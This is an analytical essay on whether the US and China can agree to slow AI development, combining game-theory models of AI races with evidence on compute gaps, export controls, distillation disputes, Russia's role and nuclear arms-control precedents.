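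People who think a pause is impossible usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to lead quickly to superintelligence. He argued that any government alarmed enough to take the dangers seriously would also see that if it fell a few months behind, it might never catch up, so the temptation to break out of a treaty would be too strong. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay that disputes this view, quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who thinks nuclear deterrence is a bad analogy. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but he argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that kept its promise not to build one would have nothing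 to retaliate with. Ash thinks restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

### How careful would each racer be?

In one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), no team can stop. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses only how much care to take, measured as a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

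In one model of the race, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a ceiling, µ. Capability decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that takes slightly less care becomes slightly more likely to win, and the smaller µ is, the more its chances improve. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. These two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), or at full safety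 if that value exceeds 1.

With µ = 2 and full enmity, the formula predicts that two teams will take full care, so there is no disaster. Adding a third team raises the probability of disaster to 33%, and having five teams raises it to 60%. Halving the enmity among the five lowers it to 20%.

Less intuitively, disaster can also become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. A leader that sees its rival close behind can be only as cautious as its lead allows, while teams that know nothing can't tell that the race is close.

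Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, full openness about capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. When skill matters more and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

The result about information complicates arms control, because an inspector who checks whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how close the race is. The model doesn't include agreements, so it can't show whether the benefit of knowing that a rival is complying outweighs the harm of knowing that it has nearly caught up. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes trust harder, and they suggest that teams might agree to leave the equilibrium together when it is especially dangerous, but their model does not include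 that choice.

### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin by granting what advocates of racing believe. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without those two beliefs, nobody would have a reason for an all-out race. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same beliefs imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

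The first danger is war. If Beijing thought an American project was about to cancel out its nuclear deterrent, it might attack the data centres and chip plants before the project finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited. Washington could count on avoiding an attack only in special circumstances. China might not have noticed what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. Washington might hide its progress, but that would be very hard with a project that size. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

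In a paper collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable, contrary to the view that speed leads towards war.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap is also the hardest case to control, since methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on the new one and developers would have little time to invent others. Even if developers could control the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American project meant to defend the country's democracy could destroy it.

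Katzke and Futerman conclude that two governments that both see all this are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

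The result in that example depends mostly on the 10, and a leader who accepts only half of the argument will set it lower. Trump, for example, wants to keep the American lead but has dismissed the danger. Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which fear of disaster isn't enough to stop a government. The government is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It goes ahead because it sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. To change that decision, someone would have to raise its estimate of the first risk or lower its estimate of the second.

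### An illustration with numbers

A small example with invented payoffs illustrates how those two beliefs interact. Two equally capable states each decide whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 50. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it −50. If either state races, a catastrophe that costs both of them 1000 has probability *p*. A state that races alone wins if there is no catastrophe, and if both race, each wins half the time. The expected payoffs for two values of *p* are as follows.

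| Choices | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races | racer 78, other −69 | racer −10, other −145 |
| Both race | 4.5 each | −77.5 each |

At 2%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the other state does (78 beats 50, and 4.5 beats −69). At 10%, they are in a stag hunt, because a state should slow down if it expects its rival to slow down (50 beats −10) but race if it expects its rival to race (−77.5 beats −145).

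The switch comes at about 4.5% because a state racing against a slower rival gains an extra 50 by winning, but a catastrophe would leave it 1100 worse off than a win, and 50 is about 4.5% of 1100. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar switch in a model built at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In their model, racing is always best if the value of a better chance of coming first exceeds the expected harm from the risk that racing adds.

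Above the switch, the decision depends on trust. A state should slow down only if it thinks that the other will slow down with a probability greater than

*t* = 75(1 − *p*) / (75(1 − *p*) + 1100*p* − 50)

A state saves 75(1 − *p*) by racing when its rival races, and gains 1100*p* − 50 by slowing down when its rival slows down. The threshold *t* falls from 93% when *p* is 5% to 53% when *p* is 10% and 16% when *p* is 30%.

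So advice about the danger can partly substitute for confidence in the other side, and vice versa. A president who thinks the danger is 10% and gives China a 40% chance of keeping its word should race. If scientists persuade the president that the danger is 30%, the same 40% is more than enough to justify slowing down. Inspectors can help by raising confidence that the rival will comply. A leader who is 60% confident should slow down only if *p* is above about 9%, but at 95% confidence the threshold falls to about 5%.

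The substitution has two limits. A leader who puts the danger below 4.5% should race even if the rival is certain to comply, so no inspection system would help. A leader who is sure the rival will race should race too, unless catastrophe is certain.

Advice also has to reach both governments. Suppose an American president puts the risk of disaster at 30% but thinks Xi puts it at 2%. For a leader who believes the risk is 2%, racing is always better, so the president should expect China to race and should race as well, despite being very worried. If the evidence behind the president's estimate also persuaded Xi, and the president knew it, the president would be more confident that China would hold back. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that cooperation requires the two governments to share an assessment of the risk and to know that they share it.

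*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses almost the same model to answer Ash. In it, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a 10% chance of doom if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50% would be right only if doom were no worse than victory is good. The essay correctly adds that a stronger fear of losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but such a fear does raise the trust required. If losing is scored as −150 in the illustration instead of −50, the threshold at *p* = 10% rises from 53% to 65%. Ash is wrong about the kind of game but has a point about secret cheating.

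The 4.5% figure depends on the loss assumed for catastrophe, so it is not an estimate of anything. If the loss were 500, the switch would come at about 8%, and if it were 10,000, at 0.5%.

### What the example leaves out

The result of the illustration depends more on two assumptions than on the payoffs. It assumes that a state that slows down alone always loses, and that a second racer adds no danger to what the first has created. Under those assumptions, a state should race whenever its rival does. But if a second racer raised the danger from 10% to 17%, slowing down would be slightly better even if the rival raced. Two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one, because each gives the other less time and either could go wrong, but nobody knows by how much.

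Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, relax the assumption about losing. In their model a state that pauses may still come first, and if it does, its AI is safe. They put the risk from a racer's AI at 15%, partly on the basis of surveys of AI researchers, and ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to make sense. Take two evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything, and little uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Their formulas then have both states racing if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. From there up to about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, each should pause whatever the other does. (Unequal states can also end up with only the weaker one racing.)

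A smaller prize lowers these thresholds. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, the argument for racing is weaker even for a government that cares nothing about safety.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, so a pause may be closer than people think. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, as well as opinion polls, new safety institutes and Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, 2026), which shows that a government can become less cautious even while the public is worried.

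All these two-state models treat each government as a single decision-maker that sets the pace, but in the United States companies set it. A company's owners would receive a large share of the gains but suffer only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, so they would probably accept more danger before slowing down than their country should. They also compete with other American companies, and a promise from Beijing would not remove that competition.

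Domestic politics also complicates the choice. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face election every four years and may prefer a quick advantage to a policy that serves the country over decades. Voters would notice if China took the lead, but a president who prevented a catastrophe would have trouble proving it to them.

Rivals also choose repeatedly whether to race, which can make cooperation easier. A state can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats, and the prospect of losing many years of cooperation may outweigh the short-term gain from cheating. But the threat fails if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither fears retaliation after the final round, so both race in it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Abraham and colleagues explain that AGI poses a related problem because whoever builds it ends the game at an unknown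 date. In their model, the threat works best when that date is probably far off and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime. A leader who expects AGI within a year or two therefore has less reason to fear retaliation.

Finally, a real government can do something between slowing down and racing, such as continuing development while spending more on safety. Roussel and colleagues expect this would sometimes be the best choice, but only under very specific conditions.

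### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The models describe what two racing states should do, but China may not be racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued this in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article in The Wire China. They reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and that China's top leaders had not made it a national priority. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and, like other sceptics, thought the real race was among American companies.

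Transformer, a publication on AI policy, adds evidence from Chinese plans and spending. The government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, focuses on using AI across industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which falls well short of a crash programme. Officials compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. The state has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious national attempt to build AGI would probably require. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks that a truly general intelligence would need a body to act in the physical world.

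Ó hÉigeartaigh develops the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. According to Transformer, whose article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him, he argues that the story of a race for decisive advantage misdescribes China's aims and could come true because people believe it. In the illustration, if Washington wrongly expects China to race, its confidence in Chinese restraint falls below the threshold and it races, so Beijing then has a real American race to respond to. There is at least anecdotal evidence of this in China. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

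Some of the people who say China is racing to build AGI profit from the claim. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A self-interested claim can still be true, so this one has to be judged on evidence from China.

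Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, draws the opposite conclusion from that evidence. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Johnson argues that Beijing pursues frontier research and wide deployment together, and that each supports the other. Deployment brings in money and political support, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreigners. He traces official interest in general AI to a 2017 national plan. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore AI's uncharted frontiers, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The city of Beijing and the science ministry have backed Zhu's institute since 2020. The city adopted measures in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai began its own programme in 2025.

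Johnson's reading of the institutes and city programmes is well supported, because they name the goal explicitly. His reading of the AI+ Initiative is less convincing. The document promotes AI agents and large models, and Johnson takes this to mean that it "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark, but that label is his own. The wording of the city programmes is ambiguous too, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a city that subsidises it may want a good all-round model for its factories. The Five-Year Plan, which appeared after Johnson wrote, partly supports him. General AI is now in China's most important planning document, as he would have predicted, but only as something to explore.

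The companies provide a better argument against Ó hÉigeartaigh. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Roussel and colleagues put the investment announced with his plans at more than $53 billion. Transformer plays down Chinese spending by comparing the roughly $2 billion raised by one start-up, Zhipu, with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. That comparison looks selective given Alibaba's figure. Even so, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings.

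The Chinese state wants leading general models but, on the public evidence, is not specifically racing to build superintelligence. Some of China's biggest companies have much greater ambitions. A country can get close to superintelligence this way without making it a national goal.

It is also unclear how much of China's restraint is a choice. Chan attributes the emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to industry constraints, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting on sheer compute would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. That restraint could end if chips became plentiful. American advocates of racing can therefore argue that even if China is not racing yet, it will start once its leaders "wake up" to AGI, as Aschenbrenner put it.

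Chinese restraint doesn't automatically make Washington more willing to slow down, either. In the illustration, a president who puts the danger at 2% gets a payoff of 78 by racing against a slow rival and only 50 by slowing down too, so news of Chinese restraint looks like a chance to win. At 10%, racing alone is worth −10, and the same news becomes a reason to stop.

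## How do unequal positions affect a bargain?

Unlike the states in the illustration, the United States and China are not equally strong. American models are some months ahead, and the United States has far more AI chips. Russia has more nuclear warheads than either country and no advanced AI of its own. Each of the three would give up something different under the same restriction, which affects what each would want in return.

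### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. These scores are rough, and the margin of error for Qwen3-Max, 140 to 153, slightly overlaps the one for Gemini.

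More recent figures suggest a lag of about four months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. This compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese with American, but nearly all Chinese models are open, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports the same lag for Chinese models from a Mozilla study. The shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that China has become much better relative to America, because the leaders have probably sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months, not four.

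Some other measures show the race as almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) reports its figure for March, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's best model. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3%. But a small percentage gap can still mean a long delay. The nine points between Gemini and Qwen were about 6% of Gemini's score, and on the earlier trend they represented more than seven months of work. All these comparisons also use released models, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April, so the American lead inside the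 laboratories may be larger.

The gap in hardware is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. It also estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them and the American company Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output would match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's would match 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

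That share may fall. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and American export controls keep its manufacturing partner from buying the machines that print the densest circuits. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The US lead in models has been roughly stable or shrinking, while its lead in chips is set to grow. American officials who look at chips and Chinese officials who look at models can therefore each conclude that their own country will be in a stronger position to bargain in two years, which gives both sides a reason to wait.

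### Where Russia stands

Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the search company Yandex have built language models, but none of them competes with the best American or Chinese ones. Russia is unlikely to catch up. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and sanctions keep most of its businesses from trading with the West, as Reuters reported. But Russia has the most nuclear warheads of the three countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 it had about 4,300 in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 600.

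| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a leading model, end of 2025 | 154 | 145 | none near the frontier |
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | very small |
| AI chip output in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | none of note |
| Nuclear warheads, January 2025 | 3,700 | 600 | 4,300 |

Russia could gain a lot from an agreement to slow down. Its nuclear warheads are the main reason the United States and China treat it as an equal. If either of them built an AI that could locate submarines or disable command networks, Russia would have nothing comparable. A cap on training would protect Russia from that, and Russia would give up almost nothing. It might still demand something in return for signing, most obviously relief from sanctions.

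Russia's ability to undermine a deal between the United States and China depends on the kind of deal. A rule about AI in nuclear command would be much less useful without Russia, which has the most warheads. Russia can also block decisions in UN forums that work by consensus, and it could shelter criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. But it can't easily undermine a cap on training, because it lacks the chips to take advantage of the other two countries' restraint. It could get those chips in future if a laboratory moved its work there to escape the cap, though a data centre large enough to exceed the cap would be hard to hide. Washington and Beijing therefore need to include Russia from the start in a nuclear rule, but could bring it into a training cap later.

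### Losing a lead, or locking in a defeat

Trump has resisted calls to slow down AI because he thinks that would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). This fear is reasonable in one respect, because a country that gives up a lead of several months may not get it back if the agreement collapses, while the country that caught up loses nothing.

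China has the opposite worry. If both countries agreed to stop where they are, Xi would be promising to stay second in a technology that American officials describe as decisive. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry complains of an American "computing power monopoly" and has offered to discuss AI on the basis of equality. After such a complaint, China could hardly sign a treaty that formalized the monopoly.

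How far each fear is justified depends on what the agreement limits. A freeze on compute and a common ceiling both treat the parties equally on paper, but a freeze would fix the present ratio, roughly seven to one in America's favour, while a ceiling would let China narrow the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the two governments capped data centres at the size of Colossus 2, the Americans could not build anything bigger, while Huawei's site could grow fourteenfold.

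The illustration from the previous section can show how a lead changes the trust each side needs. When both sides race, the leader now wins 80% of the time. Everything else stays the same, including the payoffs and the 10% chance of catastrophe if anyone races.

| Choices | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| Only the leader races | −10 | −145 |
| Only the follower races | −145 | −10 |
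| Both race | −37 | −118 |

If the follower slows down, the leader gains 60 by slowing down too (50 instead of −10). If the follower races, the leader loses 108 by slowing down (−145 instead of −37). The leader should therefore slow down only if it is at least 64% confident that the follower will, because 108/(108 + 60) is 0.64. The follower also gains 60 by slowing down if the leader does, but it loses only 27 if the leader races, since it would probably have lost the race anyway. It therefore needs only 31% confidence. Two equal states would each need 53%.

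So the country that is ahead is harder to persuade, even though both believe in the same danger. That matches the two governments' public positions fairly well, but the match isn't strong evidence, because China has so far given up nothing by offering to talk.

The main simplification is that both states value a mutual slowdown at 50, which is unlikely when one of them is ahead. If the deal freezes the ranking and is worth 75 to the leader and 25 to the follower, the leader needs only 56% confidence and the follower needs 44%. If the deal lets the follower catch up and is worth 25 to the leader and 75 to the follower, the leader needs 76% and the follower 24%. Terms that make one side easier to persuade can therefore make the other harder to persuade.

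A negotiator can push this only so far. A follower that races alone gets −10. If it considers permanent inferiority worse than that, it should race no matter how sure it is that the leader will keep its word. Better inspections therefore wouldn't change its mind, though better terms might. Losing the race outright is worth −50 in the example, so a government that saw a freeze as a slightly milder way of losing would be in this position.

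A higher estimate of the danger lowers the confidence each state needs. If the chance of catastrophe is 30% and both again value a slowdown at 50, the leader needs 23% confidence and the follower needs 7%.

### Can Washington trade its export controls?

The most obvious way to improve the terms for China would be to relax the export controls on chips and the machines that make them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it is ahead partly because of these controls. If it relaxed them, it would give up some of its lead in exchange for an agreement about how to use the rest.

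The export controls have not fully cut off China's access to American chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, which the original rules on shipping hardware did not prevent.

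On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department moved to block China's access to American AI through other countries. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements when they sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

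The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks with China. In principle he could have offered Beijing a looser rule in return for a concession on AI, but there is no sign that he did. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, American officials had already used the controls to keep relations calm, without asking China for any restraint in AI.

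Permission to buy more of Nvidia's H200 chips is unlikely to persuade Xi to limit Chinese laboratories. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese buyers had placed few orders because they were trying to build their own chip industry. Chinese companies evidently still want American compute, since it is being smuggled, so the weak demand is probably more Beijing's choice than theirs.

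Selling H200s to China would still be a serious concession if Beijing changed its mind about them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls because it calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing has more consistently asked for access to chip-making equipment, and Epoch AI's analysis suggests that memory would also be valuable to it. Washington is least willing to sell these, because they would permanently improve China's ability to make its own chips.

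Another drawback of offering China chips and machines is that the United States could not take them back if China broke its promise a year later. Access to rented compute is easier to withdraw, because the owner of a data centre can close an account the same day. A deal could let Chinese companies rent American chips for as long as China kept to its limits. China would keep any model it had already trained that way, and it might dislike depending on a supplier that could cut it off. Even so, renting seems a better basis for a trade than shipping hardware, though the November rule makes it harder to arrange.

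For now Washington will not discuss any of this in the AI talks. In September Greer called the licensed chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and the country's way of staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). There is good reason to keep the subjects apart, because the dispute over chips did a lot to spoil the 2024 Geneva meeting. The separation works for an incident channel, which requires little from either side. It would be a bigger problem for a cap on training, since the Americans would be asking China to accept a limit while refusing to discuss what China most wants in return.

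Congress could also stop a president who wanted to make the trade. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips. Xi would have reason to doubt that Trump could deliver what he promised. China could bargain with its own controls on the rare earth metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Stanciuc reports that China suspended these controls in October 2025, but it has tied the suspension to the trade truce rather than to AI.

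### The quarrel over distillation

A laboratory with fewer chips can save effort by learning from a rival's model. In distillation, developers send many questions to a strong model and train their own model on its answers. Companies commonly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, although breaking a company's terms is not necessarily illegal.

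In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The accusation came less than two weeks before the AI talks in Manhattan. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington was politicising an ordinary commercial matter. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, but said in the same statement that it was willing to hold constructive talks.

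There is little dispute that Chinese developers use the technique, but people disagree about how much of their progress it explains. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models to make up for the shortage of chips. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers the technique the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) also cites analysts who credit the efficiency of Chinese laboratories.

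The effect of an agreement to pause depends partly on how Chinese laboratories make progress. If they advance mostly by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. China might catch up during a pause, but it would have trouble going further. If its progress comes mostly from its own ideas about how to use scarce chips, it could catch up and then pull ahead. American officials who want to keep racing tend to argue both that China depends on stolen capabilities and that it would overtake America in a pause. But the more China depends on those capabilities, the less likely it is to overtake America.

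The dispute over distillation makes promises harder to trust, whichever side is right. The Americans think companies are evading existing rules, and the Chinese think Washington is inventing an offence to punish success. Neither government has suggested a rule on distillation that both could accept.

### Moscow's answer to a monopolist

The United States made its most ambitious offer from a position of strength in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and had about nine of them. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Harry Truman had sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry worldwide, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect and license the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could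 veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to reverse the order. All states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then discuss controls. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

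Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project at the start, while the Americans kept their weapons until a later stage whose timing they could influence. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American scientists would still have known how to make another, while Soviet scientists would not. The Soviet Union would also have given up its veto over punishment for violations when the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. On 1 July, during the negotiations, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

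Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, his spies had supplied American designs, and he may have been unwilling to stop under any conditions. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A country that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to accept a plan that keeps it behind in the meantime.

The order of steps would also be a problem in an AI agreement. One that required China to open its data centres first, and gave it access to chips only after inspectors were satisfied, would be much like Baruch's plan. But China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946. It already has advanced models, a few months behind the best, so it would be accepting a lag rather than an American monopoly. Russia's position in AI is now like the Soviet Union's position then.

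### China's refusal to count warheads

China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. In July 2020, when Trump's first administration was pressing China to join, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. Chinese and American officials held one round of arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended the talks the following summer over American arms sales to Taiwan. China's arsenal grew from about 320 warheads in early 2020 to about 600 in early 2025.

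The argument is partly convenient, since it lets China keep building, but it also has some logic. A treaty that set equal limits well above China's total would do nothing for Chinese security, and one that froze existing numbers would leave China with about a sixth as many weapons as the United States. Negotiators would also want to know how many weapons China has and where they are, but a small force depends more on secrecy to survive than a large one.

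If Beijing reasoned the same way about AI, it would refuse to discuss compute until it had much more, which would be well after 2028 according to Epoch AI's projections. Beijing has not stated this position. Xi and his ministers have been more willing to discuss AI than warheads, perhaps because talking about AI has not yet required them to reveal or limit anything.

China has accepted one nuclear limit while behind the United States. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, after carrying out 45 tests to the United States' more than a thousand. Neither country has ratified the treaty, though both have stopped testing. The ban treated every signatory alike and did not fix the size of anyone's arsenal, and China finished a last series of tests before it signed. This suggests China can accept being behind if it has reached a level it considers sufficient, but nobody outside its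 leadership knows what that level would be for AI.

### Does a deal need a leader or equals?

One view is that America's lead makes the present talks possible. A country that is well ahead can risk spending some time on safety, and the country behind has a reason to negotiate because it would probably lose the race. The illustration partly supports this view. It assumed that a leader who slows down while the follower races always loses, which is too pessimistic if the lead is large. If such a leader still won half the time, it would need only 40% confidence in its rival instead of 64%.

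Whether a lead of seven months, or four, is large enough for that depends on how soon the leader would notice that the follower had broken the agreement. A careful leader that found out after two months could start again and still be ahead, but after a year the lead would be gone. The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead, and a government that treats every month of it as essential won't be. Bessent describes the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason to protect it. Greer says much the same about chips.

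The opposing view is that rivals accept limits only when they are roughly equal. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports this view, and so does China's attitude to nuclear talks. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, after talks that began when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. In the illustration, too, the state that is harder to convince needs 53% confidence when the two are equal, compared with 64% when one leads.

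Unequal states have agreed to limit their arms before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit on battleships of 60% of the tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan's smaller fleet much safer in its own waters. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, though the treaty had held for more than a decade by then.

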